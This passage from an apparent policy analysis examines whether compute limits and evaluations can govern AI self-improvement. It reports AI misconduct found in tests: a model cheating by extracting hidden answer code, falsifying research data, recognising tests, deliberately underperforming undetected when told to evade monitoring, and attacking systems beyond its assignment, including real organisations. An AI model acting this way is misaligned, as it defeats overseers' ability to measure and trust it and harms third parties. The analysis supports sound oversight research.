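The scheme also needs chips that can keep trustworthy records. Hardware attestation, in which a chip uses its secret key to prove what software it is running, could partly meet this need. But an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat such protections, so Shavit wants inspectors to look for physical damage. Hundreds of thousands of older chips had gone on sale by 2023, many without the necessary features. Data centers also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit would exempt some chips from logging until inspectors could reliably tell that work from AI training.

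Researchers have since built or tested some of the parts. Recent chips support confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board warned in its June 2025 brief that confidential computing is probably not secure against every government.

AI chips do many low-precision calculations in parallel, so the same model can give slightly different results each time. A cheating operator can blame this noise when an inspector's rerun doesn't match the reported output. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes that the operator report extra information about how the chips did the calculation, so that the inspector can reproduce the output exactly and any mismatch fails the check. The paper covers running a finished model, not training one.

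Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI with confidence. But they judged in July 2025 that people could probably get around checks based on chips or attached devices until researchers made substantial progress. The UN board found experts even more divided about verification built into hardware. Optimists expected it to reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it was impossible.

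### Closer inspection exposes more secrets

Even reliable technology might not lead to an agreement, because closer inspection also reveals things unrelated to the rule. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on the national-security site War on the Rocks, treats the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks as a warning. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three a year, while the United States wanted seven.

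Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not the results of technical calculations. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests, which most needed intrusive checks.

Daley applies this to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a certain size. To check a run, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how busy they are and what data moves between them. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize compute and which sites do national-security work. Missile silos are easier to inspect because they are large, stay in one place and have an obvious purpose. Fermenters are harder because they can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factories around them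 may be full of trade secrets. An AI data center falls between the two, since it is easy to see but can do both permitted and forbidden work.

He describes a cycle in which fear of spying makes a government limit access. Limited access leaves doubts about cheating, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI could make this worse, because the same analysis that detects a forbidden training run could also reveal a laboratory's research schedule from harmless-looking reports, including old ones a rival had stored.

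Designers of privacy-preserving verification reply that inspectors can confirm compliance without seeing the secrets. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors would receive hashes instead of the model and its training data, and owners could remove sensitive storage from chips before sending them to a neutral site. Baker and colleagues suggest analyzing the data on small computing clusters guarded by both sides, with software that both have examined. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes special hardware that could confirm how much compute and data went into a training run and how large the model was.

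These designs would protect the contents of a training run better than its timing. Daley accepts that a good cryptographic protocol can limit what a single check reveals, but a year of dated reports could still show how often a laboratory trains. He wants each monitoring method to have "filterability," meaning that the inspected country can verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He thinks no one has shown that this can be achieved for frontier AI against a hostile government.

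Privacy protection also does not help find data centers that lack the special hardware, as the paper that proposes the hardware acknowledges. As a partial solution, the paper suggests matching every publicly available model to a verified training run. A model with no match would reveal hidden training, but the method would miss models that a developer used only internally.

Joint testing could at least settle what the technology can detect and what information it leaks. Daley cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin before governments agreed on any limits. IFP's proposed cheating contest would be a good start, particularly if Chinese teams took part.

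## Does limiting compute limit self-improvement?

Even if inspectors could find every hidden chip, a limit on compute would slow AI self-improvement only if it needs the compute that the rule covers. Most of the gains in a company's next model may come from better algorithms, thousands of small experiments and AI agents running on models the company already has, none of which shows up as one large training run.

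The available figures support much of this worry. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the other 90% went to experiments and to training that never directly fed into a public product. Agents are also using a growing share of the compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

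A better model doesn't always need a larger training run. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, which follows the main training run, and applied it to a smaller model. A cap set just below GPT-4.5's training compute could therefore have allowed GPT-5. Epoch AI did not expect GPT-6 to repeat this drop in compute.

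### How a fixed threshold ages

Software progress means that reaching the same capability takes less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes it to better data as well as better algorithms. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C/gᵗ after t years. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years if efficiency tripled each year, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ if it improved sixfold each year, so a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would not cover either training run.

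Estimates of g vary greatly. The first five rows of the table come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues collect, and the last two come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | FLOP needed in two years for what takes 10²⁶ now | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
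|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run, small models | 1.5× | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 11 years |
| Main training run, frontier models | 2.5× | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 years |
| Main training run, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| All training, 2025 estimate | 3.5× | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 years |
| All training, 2026 estimate | 10× | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| Catch-up, 2023–2025, median | 16× | 3.9 × 10²³ | 20 months |
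| Catch-up, 2023–2025, weighted mean | 60× | 2.8 × 10²² | 13 months |

MIRI's figures are so high partly because they measure the speed of the fall in the least training compute any model had needed to reach a given benchmark score. This shows how little compute followers need to match what leaders have already done, which may be much easier than making a new advance. It is the right measure for a rule meant to keep an existing capability from becoming widely available, but a poor guide to how fast the leaders are improving.

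The estimate is also uncertain. In the comments on the full version of the post, the author prefers the median because a few outlier models, including xAI's Grok 3, affect the mean. The author expected a gain of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Older estimates agree more closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that have the compute needed halving every six to eight months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale and got results consistent with earlier work, though they acknowledge that no single number fully captures what a model can do.

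A regulator therefore has to decide what a threshold is for. Belfield says the 10²⁶ threshold should rise over time so that it continues to affect only a few frontier systems. A threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous capability would have to fall, halving about every seven and a half months if efficiency tripled each year. It would then cover more companies, and eventually universities. Belfield accepts that major algorithmic gains would weaken the case for his plan, but like Scher and colleagues, he still relies on compute because a model's abilities are hard to know before training.

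### When more AI researchers cannot replace compute

Finding better algorithms takes compute too, because someone has to test them. If good experiments are scarce, a company with a million AI researchers could spend most of its time waiting for chips. Economists describe this with a production function:

Y = (aKᵨ + (1 − a)Lᵨ)^(1/ρ), where Kᵨ and Lᵨ stand for K and L raised to the power ρ.

Y is research output, K is research compute, and L is research labor by people or AI. The weight a lies between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is positive, enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is negative, a shortage of either input limits output no matter how much there is of the other.

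If ρ is negative and the supply of AI labor grows without limit, the labor term shrinks toward zero, because a large number raised to a negative power is very small. Research output Y then approaches a^(1/ρ) × K, a fixed multiple of compute K. More AI labor cannot raise output above this ceiling, and halving compute halves the ceiling.

The next table gives research output for a company that starts with K = L = 1 and a = ½, so output also starts at 1. Labor grows while compute stays fixed.

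| ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If ρ is −1, a cap on experimental compute would be very effective, because even unlimited AI labor could only double the company's output. If ρ is 0.5, enough AI labor could raise output far beyond that under the same cap.

AI agents also run on chips, so a cap on all research compute restricts labor as well as experiments. But it restricts labor less each year as models need less compute to reach the same performance. *The plunging price of thought* (Luke Emberson and David Roodman, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Some of that drop presumably reflects cheaper hardware, which would not help a company with a fixed set of chips. The rest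 would let a capped company run more AI researchers every year.

### What studies of the bottleneck find

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labor can replace compute, using spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by buying far more compute for each employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. The paper measures this with an elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), where a value above 1 means that labor can replace compute. The estimate was 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6.

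Researchers may need experiments close in size to their company's largest models, and those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even though chips became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, their result reversed, with σ estimated at −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and in that case Whitfill and Wu consider a rapid explosion driven by software alone fairly implausible.

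The data don't show which of these results is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training. The two figures may use different definitions of research, but if the true ratio changed over time, both values of σ could be wrong, especially the second.

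Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labor or compute. In their model it could if the product of three quantities exceeded 1:

- **Return to research:** how fast efficiency grows compared with research effort. They put this at about 1, since both seemed to be roughly tripling each year.
- **Help from AI:** how much research effort rises when models become more capable.
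- **Effect on capability:** how much better efficiency improves the next model. They put this at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The second quantity would then have to exceed 1/6.5, so each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is about 9% per point. On these figures, progress would gradually slow if compute and staffing stopped growing, which supports the case for compute limits.

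That conclusion is sensitive to the efficiency estimate. If efficiency were improving tenfold a year while research effort still tripled, the required gain would fall to about 7% a point, and 9% would be enough. But research effort may be more than tripling each year, which would raise the required gain. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration a very loose first draft. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

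Some algorithms also help only at large scale. In the table of estimates above, efficiency improved faster for frontier models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² however much the algorithms improve, so in this model a cap on training compute would eventually stop progress. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train larger ones. A cap would give them a strong reason to look for algorithms that work well with little compute, so past data may overstate how effective a cap would be.

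AI agents might also run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, starting with the low-hanging fruit. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced the compute for that process to zero, total efficiency would only double.

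The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, offers evidence on both sides. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster and that AI agents had contributed little. But contestants found these improvements with runs far below 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty's reporting duty begins. Some of the gains may not carry over to large models.

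### Time, coordination and sharing

Some delays do not depend on the amount of compute. Many steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones to finish, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they do not shorten the chain of steps in each one. A million AI researchers must also combine what they learn and avoid duplicating one another's work.

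Trammell expects AI agents to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and start with the same knowledge, but still sees a limit to how many can work together productively at once. Automated research could still cause an explosion if that limit grows fast enough. Otherwise, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. The limit matters for a compute cap because a company that already has more chips than its researchers can use well could lose some chips without slowing its research much.

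Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, distinguishes the speed of self-improvement from its tendency to sustain itself. His model has a reproduction number, much like an epidemic's, which compares how strongly each gain in AI helps produce the next with how quickly further gains become harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

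In the simplest version, extra compute speeds up research without changing that number, so a compute cap would slow a self-amplifying process without necessarily ending it. In practice, compute could still affect the number, for example if a shortage left good ideas untested. Compute can also act as a ceiling, because a company cannot deploy a model that needs more compute than the company has.

Longer cycles would also slow self-improvement. In Burtsev's model, if the reproduction number were 1.5 and each cycle took half a year, a small gain could grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year (1.5²), however much compute the company had. Adding a 60-day wait to each cycle would lower that limit to about 1.84. The figure of 1.5 is invented, and Burtsev's own scenarios are also illustrative, because nobody has measured the reproduction number for a real developer.

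### Software overhang

If a rule delays large training runs but doesn't restrict research, companies will keep finding improvements that they cannot yet use at full scale, creating a software overhang. Lifland warns that this overhang could cause a sudden burst of progress when regulators finally approve the runs. The improvements could also spread to other developers in the meantime, or China could steal them.

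If efficiency triples each year during a two-year delay, the first training run afterwards would get nine times as much from the same compute. Under the relationship between compute and capability that Cunningham and colleagues assume, this would add very roughly 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly the whole gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the jump would be about 30 points. Society would still have had two years to prepare, but the gain would arrive in a single model.

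The calculation assumes that research continues at full speed without large runs. If researchers need near-frontier experiments, a ban on large runs would slow their work and leave a smaller overhang, but the overhang could be very large if small experiments are enough. The ban would also free some compute for experiments. If OpenAI had moved all the compute it used for final runs in 2024 to experiments, its experimental compute would have increased by about 11%.

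Avoiding an overhang requires limits on research as well as training. The draft treaty would ban some of the research, while Dean and Larsen would reduce the compute available for it.

### Which amount to limit

A limit on single training runs is the easiest of these rules to define, but it covers self-improvement least well. Whitfill and Wu consider the possibility that researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of the final run. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, such an experiment would take 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the draft treaty's cap on training. A run threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which models to examine closely before training than for controlling the pace of research. The threshold needs regular revision. A regulator could also require a review when a smaller run is likely to match a model that has already crossed it.

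A limit on total research compute would work much better than a limit on each run, because a company could not evade it by dividing one large run into a thousand small ones. The limit should cover experiments, training and the agents that do research, wherever the company runs them. Lifland gives the example of capping AI research and development at 10% of compute. Any such cap depends on audited compute accounts.

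This kind of limit also weakens over time, and how fast depends on whether labor can replace compute. Suppose the agents at a capped company became ten times as productive on the same chips while its experimental compute stayed fixed. In the production function above, research output would rise to 1.8 times its earlier level if ρ were −1 and to 4.3 times if ρ were 0.5. The studies support both possibilities, so a regulator that wants to hold the pace steady should expect to lower the cap over time and should check it against measured progress.

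Rules could also apply only to companies that own or rent more than a certain number of chips. This would cover a large developer that made rapid progress through many small runs, and would exempt most startups and universities. But if the compute needed for an existing capability fell 16-fold in a year, which is MIRI's median estimate, a smaller company with a sixteenth of a leader's compute could match the leader's current model a year later.

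Small companies could also accelerate one another's research. In Burtsev's model, a network of developers can be self-amplifying even if none of them would be alone. Suppose a gain at either of two companies produces 0.8 of a further gain at that company and 0.3 at the other. The total is 1.1, which is above the self-amplification threshold of 1, although each company alone would be below it. This complicates Plan A's requirement that companies publish their research, because publication would strengthen these effects between companies. It is also a reason to use company size mainly to decide who must file detailed accounts, while still requiring smaller companies to register large clusters.

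## Can an evaluation show that the next cycle is safe?

Compute limits become less effective as algorithms improve, so a regulator also has to measure what AI models can do and how they behave. The tests of 2025 and 2026 found many specific faults. They could not show that a model was safe to use to build its successor, partly because evaluators can test only the current model, and the cycle produces a different one. Pu and colleagues point out that earlier checks may no longer apply once a system changes how it improves itself. The system might also change the procedures people use to audit or undo its work.

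### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of how much an AI system can do alone is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

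P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is ½. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would complete 92% of one-hour tasks and 22% of 40-hour tasks. These hours measure how long a person would take, and the model may finish much sooner.

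Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

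The shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem for regulators. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning it could barely separate the strongest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. It also says that METR may skip some models because its capacity is limited, which a legal duty to test every model would rule out.

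### A legal threshold at 40 hours

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. On one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

Suppose a law barred any model with a horizon of 40 hours or more from research on its successor. The table applies that invented threshold to METR's three results.

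| How METR scores cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Does the estimate reach 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | No |
| Not at all (discards those attempts) | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The same test of the same model would have produced opposite legal outcomes, and METR considers none of the three figures robust. Even under the standard method, the top of the interval falls exactly on the legal threshold, so a law based on the upper end would have stopped Sol, while one based on the estimate would have allowed it.

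A model that cheats more gets a shorter horizon under the standard method, so being less trustworthy could keep it below the threshold. Legislators could avoid this by making frequent cheating a reason to fail a model, whatever its horizon.

METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a reasonable expert judgment, but a regulator could not have derived it from the time horizon. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

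METR published newer measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had added tasks far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Longer tasks should make long horizons easier to measure, but a law would still have to specify how to score cheating.

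### Research without an answer key

The models did much worse where success depended on judgment. In one of the new tasks, METR asked them to design AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 whole research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

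A benchmark measures whether a model reached a result specified in advance. A researcher who has spent months on the same question can also judge whether an experiment was worth running and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. These skills matter in self-improvement because an agent without them can waste large amounts of compute or carry a false finding into the next model.

Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the authors may have favored approaches like their own. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since then. But METR's work inside Anthropic supports the same conclusion. According to Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, quoted by ETV Bharat, one of METR's conclusions was that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

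This is evidence against full automation in 2026, but not evidence that a self-improvement cycle is slow or safe. People can supply the missing judgment while AI does the engineering. METR found Anthropic working this way when it estimated that progress there had doubled in speed.

### Models that recognize a test

Tests of behavior have a different weakness, because a model may act differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes findings from Apollo Research, which had three days to look for deception and sabotage in six simulated environments. At the highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of samples of Astra's written reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested. One setting lower, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

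Apollo found little misbehavior. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that, given the short test and how often Astra recognized that it was being tested, such low rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment." 80,000 Hours (2026) goes further, saying the testers could not tell whether Astra was safe, but Apollo's published statement was only about what its own tests could show.

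The true rate at which Astra recognizes tests may be higher. The newsletter Transformer notes that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so it may recognize some tests without mentioning them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately score badly without being detected. A model that did this unprompted could keep its scores below a capability threshold, although OpenAI's findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

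Recognizing a test does not always change what a model does. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and let Astra and Sol each take the next step. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. Monitors flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. So the suspicions Astra wrote down do not explain its improvement over Sol, though suspicions it did not write down might.

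Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, put Astra in simulated security challenges, where it sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only targets that it correctly took to be fake, the tests would overstate the danger. Astra also took such actions less often when the instructions more clearly forbade internet access (2 of 500 runs) than when they did not say whether it was allowed (60 of 499). A rule that compares models before and after a cycle would therefore have to keep the wording of the instructions constant.

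AISI has also built tests for the setting most relevant to self-improvement. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. They tested four earlier models this way and studied whether the models could tell the simulation from real use. AISI later ran similar tests on Astra and found no sabotage.

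Even if a model could not recognize a test, a clean result would not rule out failures. If a model behaves well in n independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 500 clean runs, that limit is 0.6%, which would allow up to about 600 failures if a company's agents did 100,000 research jobs in a cycle. Evaluators would need about 300,000 clean runs to show that the rate was below one in 100,000, and those runs would have to resemble the real work.

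In June, METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it. METR warned that it might worry more if later models showed much less misbehavior, because those models might have learned to evade detection. Astra's results fit both that worry and OpenAI's explanation that better training had produced a better-behaved model, and the published tests cannot show which is right.

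### Tests that reached real systems

Testing can itself cause harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). To measure a dangerous ability, evaluators must give a model the chance to use it, often without the safeguards in customers' versions. A law that required such tests in every cycle would give models many more of these chances, so it should also set standards for containing the tests.

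OpenAI responded with stricter controls on training and evaluation. It encrypted saved copies of Astra, extended monitoring to all of the model's work with software tools, and set up alerts so staff could stop dangerous work. It also required Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use and restricted that use at first. Work that did not meet the new rules had to wait.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That reduced the immediate danger, but outsiders learned less about the models during the halt.

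METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its findings in August. In October it set out its approach to risk assessments, which allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had removed information from its report and whether any finding depended significantly on that information. This improved on the June evaluation of Sol, but Anthropic could still remove the evidence.

OpenAI also based a new test on the incident, with very hard security tasks and a tempting nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this does not show Astra would respect every boundary in real use. Astra's reasoning also often included the possibility that the task was deliberately impossible, so even a test modeled on a real incident has the recognition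 problem.

### Where to draw a red line

Before a test can stop a cycle, someone has to decide which results should stop it. In a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, researchers doubted that anyone could set such a threshold well for automated AI research. One objected that making a threshold more concrete weakens its link to an intelligence explosion.

A 40-hour time horizon illustrates that argument. An evaluator can try to measure it, but a model could reach 40 hours on software tasks and still be unable to choose a research direction. A model with a shorter horizon could also speed up research greatly if a company ran thousands of copies under human direction. A survey of 25 people cannot show what the whole field believes, but this objection doesn't depend on how many people hold it.

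Anthropic's threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress, is closer to the actual worry but much harder to measure. METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its reviewers could not determine whether those models had crossed the threshold. According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra read the later assessment as showing that Anthropic had now crossed it. A regulator should expect similar disputes, since experts with months of access can disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold.

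Several lower thresholds with modest consequences would probably work better than a single high threshold that stops everything. For example, a long time horizon could trigger closer testing, and a rapid rise in measured progress could trigger a temporary limit on research use. A false alarm would then do less harm, and the regulator could act before the evidence was conclusive.

### Safety margins, access and real use

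The simplest way to deal with uncertain measurements is to widen the safety margin. If legislators considered a 40-hour time horizon dangerous, they could set the legal threshold at 10 hours. Sol's estimate would then have exceeded that threshold however METR scored the cheating. But restrictions would also take effect earlier. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America says METR's original chart showed, models would reach 10 hours about eight months before they reached 40.

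But a margin works only against errors of a predictable size. Under METR's standard scoring, the upper end of Sol's interval was about 3.5 times the estimate. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, the upper end was about 160 times the estimate, which no practical margin could cover. A margin also wouldn't be reliable against a model that deliberately underperformed, since nobody would know how much ability it was hiding.

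Continuous access deals with some of these gaps. In its June report on Sol, METR argued that checking whether models were merely learning to evade monitoring required deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide. Access also changed METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the speedup at 1.7 times, but METR estimated 1.9 because it included unreleased models.

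The pace of development is another reason for evaluators to stay inside a company. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic completed three of the unreleased models between July and October, while METR's investigation took 11 weeks. An evaluator who started over with each model would soon be assessing models the company had already replaced.

Evaluators with access still have to use judgment. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Because of the redactions, the public also had to rely on METR's judgment more than METR considered ideal.

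Evidence from real use avoids many of the problems with artificial tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. He finds that the length of task AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of that chart predict. He thinks benchmarks favor tidy tasks with automatic checks. His findings are a good reason to doubt forecasts based only on time horizons, but the data may not be representative, because companies decide which data to publish and staff decide which tasks to give AI. Naam notes that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

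His data also measure what models can do, not whether people can trust them. OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks comes closer to testing trust. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real record from a pair, that model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect simulation. The replay is therefore fairly realistic, but its tasks come from work that staff gave earlier models, so they may not include the riskiest work a new model would do.

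Real use can reveal failures that tests miss, but it requires letting the model do some of the research. A new model could start with limited research tasks under close monitoring, as OpenAI did with Astra, and get more freedom as its record grew. Evaluators would have to start a new record whenever the company substantially changed the model or the method used to improve it. Even a long record would be weak evidence about a model that behaved well only until it had a chance to do serious damage.

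## Could the rules be enforced across borders?

Governments can enforce even a reliable evaluation only on the developers they can reach. Several governments had passed laws on advanced AI by December 2026, but none of the laws in the table requires a developer to get permission before using a model to build its successor.

| Law | Trigger | Does it cover internal use? | Who audits | Maximum penalty |
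|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and placed on the EU market | Mostly not, if the company keeps the model to itself | No compulsory outside auditor, but the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Partly: large developers send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
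| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Partly, much as in California | No compulsory outside auditor; a new state office oversees developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's rules on generative AI services | Offering a service to the public in China, with no compute threshold | No | The provider assesses its own service, and the regulator reviews services that could influence public opinion | Warnings, suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

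A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1.5 billion under the AI Act, but the fine in California is $1 million, or about ten minutes of that revenue. California does at least ask companies about internal use, but no official has to check their answers.

Congress may go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. Democrats will control both chambers from January but will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

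The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six US technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, is weaker than any of these laws. In it, the companies say they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The word "will" appears only in their promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, the US committee that screens foreign investment must be able to verify, monitor and enforce its binding agreements. The accord meets none of these conditions, and it covers no foreign developer.

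### Reaching a developer in another country

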